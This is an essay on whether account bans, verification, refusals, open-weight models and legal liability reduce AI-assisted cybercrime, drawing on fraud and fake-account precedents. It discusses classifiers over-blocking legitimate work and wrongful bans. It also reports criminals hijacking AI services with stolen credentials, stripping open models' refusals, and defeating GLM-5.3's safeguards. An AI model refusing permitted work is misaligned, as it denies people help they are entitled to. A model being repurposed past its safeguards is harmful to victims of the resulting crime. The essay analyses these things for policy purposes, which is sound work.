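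AI companies can monitor some customers less closely than others. Some Azure customers with highly sensitive data can apply to stop Microsoft from storing their prompts and having staff review them. These customers are unlikely to be low-skill offenders, but somebody who stole access from one of them would be harder to trace. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes an Anthropic system meant to protect business data as well as immediate deletion would, while still letting the company police misuse.

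An AI company can also see a request without knowing who sent it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off its two newest models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order at the end of the month. A company that cannot tell its users' nationality will also have trouble telling whether a new customer is one it has already banned.

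A request may not reveal its purpose, because a program that copies files looks much the same whether it makes backups or steals data. Bans also often come too late. A spammer needs an account that lasts, so suspending it after two days prevents most of its spam, but someone who wanted one working program may not mind losing the account they used to get it. For such users, blocking the request during the conversation matters more than banning the account.

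Bans also cost AI users less than they cost PayPal users. PayPal froze the money in the accounts it closed, whereas a banned AI user loses at most a subscription, or nothing on a free plan. Verified users have more to lose because their access is tied to a name and passport, or to a company's reputation, and they could not replace it quickly.

### The market in fake accounts

How well bans work depends on how cheaply people can get new accounts. The closest measured precedent is the trade in fake Twitter accounts. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Kurt Thomas and colleagues bought about 121,000 accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, typically for a few cents each. During active months, these sellers registered 10–20% of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam.

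The researchers used their purchases to find what each seller's accounts had in common, such as how the seller generated names and automated sign-ups. From these patterns they built a classifier that identified several million accounts, including ones not yet sold. Twitter then suspended 95% of them.

The team immediately ordered about 14,000 more accounts from the ten sellers they thought had the largest stocks. About 90% no longer worked when they arrived. One seller complained that all its stock was gone and that every competitor had the same problem. Two weeks later the team bought about 6,900 more, and 46% of them worked, so the market was recovering faster than booter attacks did after the 2022 seizures. Thomas and his co-authors concluded that a lasting effect would require Twitter to make registration more expensive and to catch fake accounts at sign-up.

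The purchases measured how hard it was to obtain an account, but not how much less spam people received. A spammer with accounts in reserve might hardly have been affected. The purchases are still better evidence than any AI company has published, because the researchers tested the sellers' accounts before and after the mass suspension.

Many services raise the price of registration by asking for a phone number. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Thomas et al., 2014) studied whether this worked at Google. The researchers bought 4,695 phone-verified accounts over ten months and examined a random sample of 300,000 accounts that Google had disabled for abuse. Sellers had found cheap supplies of phone numbers, and the market price of a verified account fell by 30–40% until Google penalised verifications that used the phone companies most often involved in abuse. A verification step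 is therefore only as strong as the cheapest way of passing it, and that cost changes as sellers adapt. Passport checks should cost more to defeat than phone checks, but Google's experience suggests that a company would need to keep monitoring the price of verified accounts.

Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud* describes a later case against a seller of accounts instead of the accounts themselves. The seller, a group in Vietnam that Microsoft calls Storm-1152, had created some 750 million fake Microsoft accounts for sale, and its customers included ransomware gangs. In December 2023 Microsoft took control of the group's websites through a civil lawsuit, and the traffic of people and programs signing up for accounts fell by about 60%. That roughly matched the share of sign-ups that Microsoft and its partners had been identifying as abusive, so nearly all the abuse seems to have stopped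 at first.

The group came back with a new site, and Microsoft filed a second lawsuit in July 2024. The lead lawyer said that the group's activity had stayed near zero "for quite some time", but Microsoft gives no monthly figures. If the recovery took months, it was much slower than the Twitter sellers'. One likely reason is that Microsoft considered Storm-1152 the largest seller of such accounts, while Twitter faced many sellers. Microsoft had also named three people in court, which may have frightened them more than losing some of their stock of accounts.

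Fake accounts hurt legitimate users too. In March 2023, a flood of fake sign-ups caused outages for a Microsoft customer, which then refused every new user with an Outlook or Hotmail address.

### Storm-2139 and the resale of AI access

Microsoft used the same kind of lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members collected customers' login credentials exposed on public sites, used them to enter AI services, altered what the services would do, and sold access to others. Buyers used it mainly to make sexual images, including images of celebrities who had not consented.

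Microsoft divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools, providers, who adapted and sold them at various prices, and users. The booter trade has the same structure, including the tiers of service. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that Microsoft noticed the stolen credentials in late July 2024 and sued ten unidentified people that December. The court let it seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer cases to the police.

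Microsoft's action against Storm-2139 resembles a booter seizure, except that Storm-2139's product ran on Microsoft's own computers. Microsoft could therefore cancel the stolen credentials whether or not the website survived, which the FBI cannot do. Taking down the website and cancelling the credentials together should hurt a reseller more than either one alone.

However, Teiss, a British cybersecurity publication, reports evidence that the group had also targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google. Unless those companies also cut it off, the group could resell stolen access to their services instead.

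Microsoft's evidence that the seizure worked is the members' reaction. They speculated about who the defendants were, blamed one another, and posted the names and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Some sent the lawyers tips about other members. One tip alleged that a single reselling service had more than 3,500 users, though its sender was trying to get a rival into trouble. Microsoft concludes that legal action can have a "powerful deterrent impact". The reaction shows that members were alarmed, but alarm may not reduce crime, since HackForums users also became more afraid of arrest and booter attacks still returned to normal. Microsoft could have supplied better evidence by counting harmful requests made with stolen credentials before and after the seizure, much as it counted sign-ups in the Storm-1152 case.

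Resellers can make criminal AI tools look more independent of AI companies than they are. Security Affairs describes Xanthorox, which was presented as a privately built AI for writing malware and scam emails but ran on a mix of commercial and open-source tools. A ban could therefore have cut off its makers' access to the commercial tools.

Finding the reseller is the hard part, because a request made with a stolen key seems to come from a legitimate customer. In one case Anthropic describes, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic now requires the organisations in its verification programme to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys in the lowest tier too. A thief could then use a stolen key for days instead of weeks, unless the theft also gave them a way to obtain the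 next key.

### Refusals and search adverts

An AI model's refusal, like the NCA's search adverts, reaches people while they are looking for help. The NCA told teenagers that booting was illegal. When OpenAI's default model blocks a request, the user may see the message "This chat was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk", with advice to rephrase the request if this seems wrong and a link to apply for verified access. The message is written for innocent users and is reasonable for them, but it does not mention the law. An offender could take the advice to rephrase as a sign that the same request might be accepted in different words.

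Many recipients are innocent. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude to look for interesting patterns in the new settings of a common programming tool and receiving a notice that the request seemed to break Anthropic's rules. Anthropic accepts such mistakes because it wants to be cautious. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful one has to look very safe to get through. The classifier it trained after the Amazon report stops the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more ordinary coding work.

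The NCA's adverts reached many non-offenders too without harming them, whereas a wrongful refusal denies someone help with a legitimate request. Unlike an advert, a refusal also withholds help from offenders, so it can prevent harm even if its message persuades nobody.

An AI company can also see what the same account asks for next, which is useful for research, whereas nobody could follow the people who saw the adverts.

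### What the companies leave out

The companies publish little that would show whether bans work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) concentrates on how attackers use AI, as do most such reports. OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but a network may be three people or several hundred. Anthropic's transparency reports give the fullest figures on individual accounts. The reports that Anthropic (2025) published in February and Anthropic (2025) in August cover the first two periods below, and Anthropic has since added the others:

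| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold in the first half of 2026. The rise could reflect more misuse, more customers, better detection or a few sellers registering accounts in bulk. The totals also do not separate bans for crime from bans for signing up in an unsupported country. The number of accounts can far exceed the number of people behind them, as with Storm-1152's 750 million accounts.

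In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal, or 0.4% of the total. This is roughly the minimum number of wrongful bans, because some wrongly banned users will not have appealed and Anthropic may have rejected some good appeals. If the users who never appealed had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, the number would be about 1.2 million, but that is probably too high because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The success rate of appeals also tripled in half a year, which suggests either that the bans became less accurate or that reviewers became more lenient.

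The companies also do not report how many banned users return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions a probably Russian influence operation that came back, but this shows only that some do. It is also unclear how many banned users go elsewhere. The same report describes a growing number of offenders who seemed to use several AI models, as does OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). Someone who already uses two companies' models can easily do without one of them. Such users make *d* large in the displacement formula, but the companies' reports do not give a value for it.

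### How a company could test its bans

A company could measure much of this by staggering its bans. It would randomly split the users it had decided to ban for less serious offences, banning half at once and the other half 30 days later. Classifiers would block harmful requests from both groups throughout, so the delay would not knowingly give anyone dangerous help. The company would ban serious offenders immediately and leave them out of the experiment.

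The company would then count how many people in each group made another harmful request within the 30 days, on any account it could link to them. If banned users simply opened new accounts, the two groups would look alike. The number of users needed in each group depends on the two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂, that the company wants to tell apart. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, it is about

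7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If 40% of the delayed group and 35% of the banned group tried again, an experiment would need about 1,500 users in each group to detect the difference. Anthropic bans that many accounts in minutes, but far fewer for cyber misuse that it has investigated in detail. The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, split into two groups, would be enough to detect a difference of about nine percentage points.

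A fall in harmful requests at one company could mean that people stopped or that they moved to a competitor. To tell the two apart, companies could send scrambled versions of users' identifying details to an independent body, which would report only how many of one company's banned users appeared at another. Privacy law might limit this sharing, and the count would miss people who use open-weight models.

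The wording of refusals would be easier to test. The company could randomly add a sentence to some refusals saying that using such a program on someone else's computer is a crime, then compare how many people in each group tried again. Google would not influence who saw which message, unlike with the Dutch adverts.

To estimate how often bans are wrongful, reviewers who did not know the original decision could re-examine a random sample of banned accounts, including those whose owners never appealed. With 2,000 accounts, they could measure a 5% error rate to within about one percentage point.

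Researchers could study resellers using the Twitter study as a model. With the companies' consent, they could buy resold access every week before and after a wave of enforcement, recording its price and checking whether it still worked. A rising price or a growing share of accounts that had stopped working would show that enforcement had made access harder to get.

The main experiment's weak point is linking accounts. Unlike users who still have their accounts, banned users have a reason to disguise themselves when they return, so the company would miss more repeat attempts in the banned group and bans would look more effective than they are. The weekly purchases would provide a check on this. If bans seemed to be working but resold access stayed cheap and plentiful, many of the users who appeared to have left would probably still be using the service under other names.

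## Open-weight models as a substitute for banned accounts

A banned user who opens another account still sends every request to the company's computers, where classifiers can block it, but the company can't block requests that the user sends to an open-weight model running elsewhere. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, and anyone with the files can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. A ban therefore deprives an offender only of capabilities that open models don't yet have.

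### How far open models trail

Researchers usually state the gap between open and hosted models as a time lag. They score an open model on a set of tests, find the first hosted model that did at least as well, and count the days between them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

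The lag was only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot released the model's weights (the files needed to run it). Other open models that Raschka checked were 71 to 175 days behind when they came out. The lag grows each day until a better open model appears, so these figures understate the gap that a banned user typically faces.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months. The estimate uses a cybersecurity version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines the results of different tests. The best open model on that index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

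The two estimates differ partly because open models are further behind at hacking than at other things. On Epoch AI's general index, they lagged by an average of four months in early 2026. The estimates also differ because Moonshot released Kimi's weights after Barry's estimate came out.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compared models on AISI's own hacking tests. These included 70 short tasks and simulated company networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break into and would take a human expert about 20 hours. An earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, matched hosted models released four months before it on the short tasks and nearly seven months before it on the networks. AISI puts less weight on the second figure because it tested fewer networks than tasks. The lag was six to ten months in 2025.

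Kimi has since done better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 five months before Kimi's weights came out. AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held since July, while the hacking ability available to anyone has risen.

Some of these figures may overstate open models' ability. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public data, but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises a model's score more than its ability. Offenders' tasks are not on any test, so the lag they experience may be closer to the private figure.

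However, classifiers block risky requests to hosted models, so ordinary customers cannot use those models' full abilities. Open models have little protection of this kind. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Even without a ban, an open model may already be more useful to an offender whose requests the classifiers would catch.

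### Which crimes need the newest models

A lag of several months matters only if the offender's task is too hard for older models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap by comparing the longest tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. That length doubles about every 5.5 months for hosted models. Open models are about 4.4 months behind, or 0.8 of a doubling, so hosted models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^0.8). Mozilla concludes that either kind is adequate for tasks under eight hours.

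Much low-skill crime falls well below that. Most of the banned accounts Anthropic studied were used to seek help with malware, and few to seek help with moving through a network after breaking in. Lawfare describes an attacker whose vague prompts left Claude to find weaknesses, write the attack code and collect the data. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which are no longer leading models, and Lawfare argues that a model running on the attacker's own computer could now do the same. This is a judgement about one case, and nobody has rerun the attack with an open model.

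Open models can also do some things that few human attackers could. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports experiments in which GLM-5.3 used published fixes to work out how to attack the Firefox browser before users received the update. It succeeded against six releases, at about $1,000 each. That is cheap for a professional criminal but 50 to 100 times the price of a month's booter subscription, and AI researchers ran the experiments, rather than low-skill attackers.

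### Whether a beginner can use a substitute

The best open models are too large for a home computer. Song (2026), in an article for the Korean news site Wikitree, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Even at half a byte each, they would need 1.4 terabytes of memory. A top gaming graphics card has about 32 gigabytes, so holding the model would take about 44 of them.

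Smaller models can run at home, but they are further behind the leading models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of leading models within a year. If that still holds, the best model a beginner can run at home today is roughly as good as the best hosted model of late 2025.

Most people who want a better model have to rent access from one of the many companies that host open models, usually at a low price. AISI estimates that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the Claude models it matched. An offender who rents access needs no special equipment and little more skill than a ChatGPT user.

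### Where offenders go

The most direct evidence on offenders' preferences comes from the security company ReliaQuest, which reviewed discussions on criminal forums for *How Threat Actors Are Using AI in Real Attacks* (2026). The chapter *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* reports that people still want the leading hosted models for high-quality work but increasingly choose uncensored open ones. Open models are less capable, but they don't refuse partway through a job and can run in private. One user of a Russian-language forum complained that the censorship in GPT models "gets stronger and stronger with each update".

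ReliaQuest does not say how many posts it read or how many people had switched, so its evidence shows a shift toward open-weight models but not how common it is. Its sources also include prominent Russian-language forums, whose members are probably more committed than the beginners in the Cambridge collection. Some of those beginners found older open models slow and disappointing.

There is less sign of a move to open models in data from offenders' own computers. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the people whose logs Cisco Talos recovered mostly used closed models. But Talos collected many of those logs from machines running commercial coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, so someone who used only open models would have been less likely to appear. Britain's NCSC has said that attackers rely on cheap open models or illegal resellers of hosted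 ones, but not which is more common.

ReliaQuest found a seller asking $140 for accounts that AI companies had approved for security work. The seller later asked up to $600, citing high demand. Subscriptions to WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, cost $15 to $50 a month. If open models were a full substitute, buyers would have little reason to pay so much more for a hosted one. However, ReliaQuest could not confirm that the accounts were genuine, and the asking prices don't show that anyone bought them.

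### What a ban is worth

These considerations can be put into the formula *s*(1 − *d*), where *s* is now the share of AI-dependent offences that people commit with hosted models whose owners enforce bans. Let *n* be the share of those offences that need abilities open models lack, and *u* the share of banned users who are able and willing to use an open model when one is good enough. Then *d* = (1 − *n*) × *u*. The values below are invented, with *s* at 0.8 throughout:

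| Case | *n* | *u* | *d* | Fall in AI-dependent offences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners, simple tasks, must install a model themselves | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 57% |
| Beginners, simple tasks, can rent one on a website | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 19% |
| Skilled offenders, simple tasks | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 8% |
| Skilled offenders, hard tasks | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 42% |

All four figures are upper limits, because the calculation leaves out people who open a new account or move to another hosted model. Bans have the most effect on beginners with no easy substitute and on skilled offenders attempting something new. For beginners, access to a convenient rental site reduces the effect of a ban by two-thirds.

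The lag also means that a ban only delays some offences. Suppose a new ability would let banned users commit 100 extra offences a month, and they cannot get it elsewhere until an open model catches up. The ban prevents 300 offences if the lag is three months and 700 if it is seven. After that, it prevents offences only by people who do not switch to the open model. Hosted models keep improving, so providers always have a newer ability to withhold, but banned users can soon get each one elsewhere.

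### Hosts, libraries and cloud companies

Someone who rents access to an open-weight model again depends on a provider that can see requests and close accounts. Hosting the largest models also takes expensive hardware, so fewer companies can do it than can host a booter's website.

However, this is a weak chokepoint by the tests that Clayton and colleagues proposed. Every host can offer the same model, so a banned customer loses nothing by moving to another, whereas someone banned from Claude cannot get Claude from OpenAI. Some hosts are also in countries that would not cooperate with Western police. Pressure on the well-known hosts would make access harder for beginners, who tend to use whatever is easiest to find, but probably wouldn't stop anyone more determined.

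Criminal resellers could be a better target. Rapid7, another security company, finds that most AI services sold to criminals are commercial or open models, repackaged and sold by subscription, often through Telegram. Police can seize these sellers' sites as they do booter sites, presumably with similar results. The original WormGPT has already closed, and the subscriptions ReliaQuest found were for a copycat using its name.

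Model libraries, the websites from which people download open models, are more concentrated. In July 2026 the security company ThreatDown counted over 6,000 models on the largest, Hugging Face, that their publishers described as free of guardrails. People and programs had downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. The download count is a poor measure of the number of offenders, since one automated system can download the same file thousands of times and many users have lawful reasons to want a model that never refuses. Hugging Face could remove such models, much as HackForums removed its booter section, but this might have less effect because copies of a model work as well as the original, whereas a forum loses its value when its members scatter.

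The developer has the most control, but only until it releases the weights. In mid-August, Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights were public by mid-September. Such a delay lengthens the lag for everyone, including people no company has ever banned.

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce also proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, as banks do. The companies would have had to collect names, addresses and payment details, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

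The rule was still a proposal when President Biden left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the 2023 order that was the basis for the reports on AI training. Trump's own January 2021 order, the basis for the identity checks, remained in force, but it directed the department to write rules and did not itself require companies to check identities.

The rule would have done little about low-skill offenders even if it had taken effect. It covered services on which customers can run their own software, so it would probably not have covered a website that sells answers from an open model. It was also aimed at foreigners, so an American teenager would only have had to show that they were American. Google's experience with phone verification suggests that sellers would soon have offered ready-verified accounts, but every honest foreign customer would have had to hand over personal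 details to rent a server.

### Time for defenders, costs for honest users

This evidence suggests that control over hosted models gives defenders time to prepare. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders who had early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before criminals had anything similar. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Mythos Preview. Simple methods defeated its safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its caution was worthwhile, but AISI also describes the lag as time to prepare.

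Defenders seem to have used at least some of that time. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers issued security fixes at record rates in the months after June 2026. But a fix protects only people who install it. The attacks that the NCSC described in November exploited weaknesses that were already known, and a head start in finding new weaknesses doesn't protect an organisation from one it has left open for years.

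The opposite conclusion is that these controls mainly burden honest users. Offenders can move to an open model, while businesses under contract and students doing homework stay and put up with refusals, identity checks and having their data stored. Security testers are affected most because their requests look most like an attacker's. Nick Biasini of Talos had hoped for stronger guardrails, but he told Axios that the models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living.

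The strength of each argument depends on the restriction. Holding back a new model for a few months inconveniences relatively few people and denies offenders something they cannot get elsewhere. Blocking routine hacking questions affects far more people, and the offenders it stops are mostly those who will not look for a substitute. These offenders are often beginners, however, and ReliaQuest argues that guardrails are worth having even when they only push offenders towards worse models.

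AI companies could therefore review each block when an open model becomes able to do the same task. A company could relax a block if a beginner can get the same help from a rental website in a few minutes, because the block then protects few people. The block still protects some people if the only substitute needs a rack of graphics cards.

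## Whether legal liability makes providers act

PayPal, HackForums and the AI companies mostly decided for themselves how much to do about offenders among their customers. Making providers legally liable for harm that other people do with their services would give them a financial reason to do more. Britain has tried a similar rule with banks. Fraud fell in the first year, but some of it probably moved to payments that the rule does not cover.

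### The argument for liability

*Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman and Posner, 2004) makes the standard economic case for liability, arguing that internet providers should bear some of the cost when subscribers spread malicious code or launch attacks.

The argument starts with a delivery driver who works for a shop. If the driver is easy to identify and can afford to pay for an accident, the law need not hold the shop responsible, because the two can agree in a contract who inspects the van and who pays for a crash. If the driver has no money, the shop gains by leaving the responsibility with the driver. Victims can then collect very little, and neither the shop nor the driver has enough reason to be careful. Courts therefore make employers pay. People who release malicious code are like the penniless driver, since they are hard to find and can cause far more damage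 than they could pay for.

Holding someone other than the wrongdoer liable makes sense only if it reduces harm. An employer can screen and train drivers, and an internet provider can notice when a home computer starts sending a continuous stream of data. Even a company that can do nothing more to prevent harm might have to pay for it, so that its prices reflect the damage and people buy less of the risky product.

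The reason for making a company pay affects which liability rule fits. Negligence suits harm the company could have prevented, because it pays only if it failed to take a reasonable precaution. If the harm comes with the business, strict liability fits better, since the company pays however careful it was. Lichtman and Posner based their case for provider liability mainly on prevention. They were wary of making providers pay for unavoidable harm, because that would raise the price of internet access without crediting providers for the benefits new subscribers bring to other people.

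The ability to prevent harm isn't always enough to justify liability. A telephone company could detect crank calls by studying calling patterns, but it would invade its customers' privacy and interrupt many legitimate calls to stop a minor nuisance.

An AI company has more control than an internet provider, but its part in the harm is harder to see. A virus reaches its victim through the provider's network, while malware written with an AI model may never touch the AI company's computers again.

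### What it might cost honest customers

The most common objection to liability is that companies would become too cautious. Lichtman and Posner quote the law professor Neal Katyal, who pointed out that a provider earns little from a risky subscriber and would quickly drop such people if it were liable for what they did. An AI company would have the same incentive, because a subscription may bring in a few tens of dollars a month, while a successful lawsuit could cost millions.

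Lichtman and Posner reply that if liability drives away people who ought to be online, the government should subsidise their access rather than waive liability. They note that restaurants benefit their neighbours by drawing crowds, but nobody suggests that cities stop enforcing the health code to keep them open. They add that viruses drive people away too, and do so indiscriminately, while a provider facing liability would mainly exclude the riskiest subscribers.

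This reply is less convincing for AI companies, because a subsidy would not help a security tester whose requests the company refuses to answer.

Rules on removing online content show how liability can push providers towards caution. Germany's law on social networks allows fines of up to €50 million for companies that systematically fail to remove certain illegal posts within 24 hours. Fiala and Husovec (2018) argue that such rules inevitably lead companies to remove a lot of legitimate material, because leaving a post up can cost them a lot of money, while removing it rarely does. American copyright law also encourages removal, since it protects a provider that removes material in good faith even if the material turns out to be lawful.

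Liability could also increase surveillance. Lichtman and Posner suggested that internet providers compare each customer's traffic with their usual pattern and store records of the traffic's size and timing, but not its content, which the police could obtain with a court order. That compromise would not work for AI, because the size and timing of a request reveal almost nothing about whether it is criminal. An AI company would have to examine what people write, including questions about their health and their work.

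### Who benefits from a removal

Companies respond to complaints at very different speeds. Moore and Clayton (2009), in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, compared how long different kinds of illegal website stayed online. Sites that imitated banks usually disappeared within days. Sites with images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal almost everywhere, often lasted for weeks.

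Moore and Clayton concluded that the incentives of whoever requested a website's removal mattered more than legal penalties or the criminals' attempts to stay online. A bank loses money while a copy of its website is up, so it pays specialists to contact hosts anywhere in the world. Hotlines that handled child abuse images usually passed foreign cases to the police or a hotline in the other country, which added delays. Websites that recruited "money mules", people who pass on stolen money, also outlasted the fake bank sites. These recruitment sites harmed banks in general, so no single bank had much reason to pursue them.

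No single victim of booters or AI-written malware has much reason to keep complaining either. Liability would deal with this by making the provider lose money.

Internet providers may need such an incentive to clean up their customers' infected computers. Only the provider can tell which customer is using an internet address. But *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* (2012) explains that an infection often harms neither the customer nor the provider, while every warning risks an expensive call to the provider's help desk. Dutch providers claimed to notify all customers they knew were infected, but a survey found that they notified or quarantined only about 10% of infected customers.

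Quarantine works when a provider uses it. Cetin and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in 2019 with a Dutch provider and about 220 customers whose devices were infected with the Mirai botnet program. The provider put some customers in a "walled garden", which blocks most internet access and shows instructions for cleaning the device. *Internet Service Providers' and Individuals' Attitudes, Barriers, and Incentives to Secure IoT* (2022) reports that this removed 92% of infections within 14 days. Emails alone had no observable effect, as *Am I Infected?* (2025) also notes.

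The 92% overstates what quarantine achieved, because many infections end without help. Mirai usually disappears when the owner restarts the device, and Cetin and colleagues found that 58–74% of infections cleared up among customers who received no warning. Quarantine therefore raised the cleanup rate by 18 to 34 percentage points. The provider had agreed to take part, so the experiment doesn't show how an unwilling one would respond to a legal duty. The experiment and the unanswered emails both suggest that a law requiring only warnings would achieve little.

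### Britain makes payment firms pay for fraud

In an authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money, for example for goods that do not exist. Before October 2024, some British banks refunded victims under a voluntary code. Since then, payment firms have had to refund eligible individuals, very small businesses and charities up to £85,000 a claim for payments within Britain. The victim's bank and the firm that received the money each pay half, so firms that open accounts for criminals now pay for frauds that seldom cost them anything before.

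Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) compares the rule's first year with 2023. The Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rule, commissioned the evaluation. Frontier left out the first nine months of 2024, when firms were already preparing for it, and counted frauds by the date they happened.

| Measure | Before the rule | After October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud per £1 million of Faster Payments (Britain's instant bank transfers) | £181 | £116 |
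| Fraudulent payments a month | about 39,600 | about 34,700 |
| Share of losses that firms refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Yearly losses on international payments, which the rule does not cover | £21 million | £60 million |

After seasonal adjustment, the value of fraud fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The five firms with the most to lose, because they had received the most fraud relative to their payments, cut it by 52–94%. The five that had received the least cut it by up to 23%, and some did not cut it at all. In *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, the Payment Systems Regulator takes this pattern as evidence that the incentives are working.

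That is a reasonable inference, and firms also told Frontier that the rule had made them hold suspicious payments and monitor incoming money more closely. But the rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Firms with unusually bad figures in one period also tend to improve in the next, even without a change in the law. This could explain part of the pattern but probably not all of it, because the figures fell by more than half at all five of the worst firms.

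Some fraud probably also moved to international payments, where losses had been stable from 2020 to 2023 and then rose by £39 million in two years. Frontier could not determine how much of this rise the rule had caused. If the rule caused all of it, the net reduction in fraud was £34 million a year, less than the £44–56 million a year that firms spent on prevention, claims handling and compliance. If the rule caused none of it, the policy saved £17–29 million a year more than it cost.

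Frontier considers its estimate conservative because fraud would probably have grown without the rule, and because victims had not yet reported some of the first year's frauds. Including those frauds at the same rate raises the estimated reduction to £91 million.

Figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, look much worse. APP fraud losses rose 19% in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *UK APP Fraud Jumps 19% as Scammers Abuse Online Platforms* (2026). In the first half of 2026, losses rose 22% to £316 million and cases rose 25% to 138,345, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

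Frontier attributes the 2025 rise to UK Finance counting a case when the bank closes the claim. Victims of investment fraud may take around 18 months to report it, so many of the frauds in the 2025 figures happened before the rule. This explanation works less well for 2026, because a claim made then after an 18-month delay would concern a fraud from around the time the rule began or later. Victims also usually notice purchase scams sooner, and these made up about 69% of cases in the first half of 2026, averaging about £690 each. UK Finance counts international payments and larger companies, so some of the rise may be in payments the rule doesn't cover. Still, the 21% fall covers only the first year and may not have lasted.

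The British results also bear on the objections to liability. Customers do not seem to have become careless, perhaps because only 24% of consumers knew about the rule. Firms rejected about 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. Frontier found that extra checks fell mainly on higher-risk payments and found little evidence of wider harm to honest customers. Refunds cost most firms little or no more than before, but one firm's refund bill rose by 2.6% of its revenue, and smaller firms found the costs harder to absorb.

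Publicity had much less effect than liability. From October 2023 the regulator published how much fraud the largest banking groups had and how much they refunded. Banks used the figures to compare themselves with others, but Frontier found limited evidence that publication directly changed what they spent or how much they refunded. By contrast, the two Dutch internet providers improved after seeing how their infection rates compared with others'. They had fallen well behind on a problem that a modest budget could fix, which may not be true of a bank facing organised fraudsters.

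### Companies that bear none of the cost

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) estimates that 66% of APP frauds in 2025 began online and 17% through phone networks, but only payment firms must refund victims. UK Finance says that reimbursement "is not stopping the fraud" and wants technology and phone companies to contribute. Its members would benefit if other companies shared the cost, but Lichtman and Posner's reasoning supports the request. An online marketplace can remove a fake seller before anyone pays, while a bank sees the fraud only at the end and must guess from a single transfer whether the payment is fraudulent. In a trial with one large platform, sharing the banks' intelligence increased the detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%.

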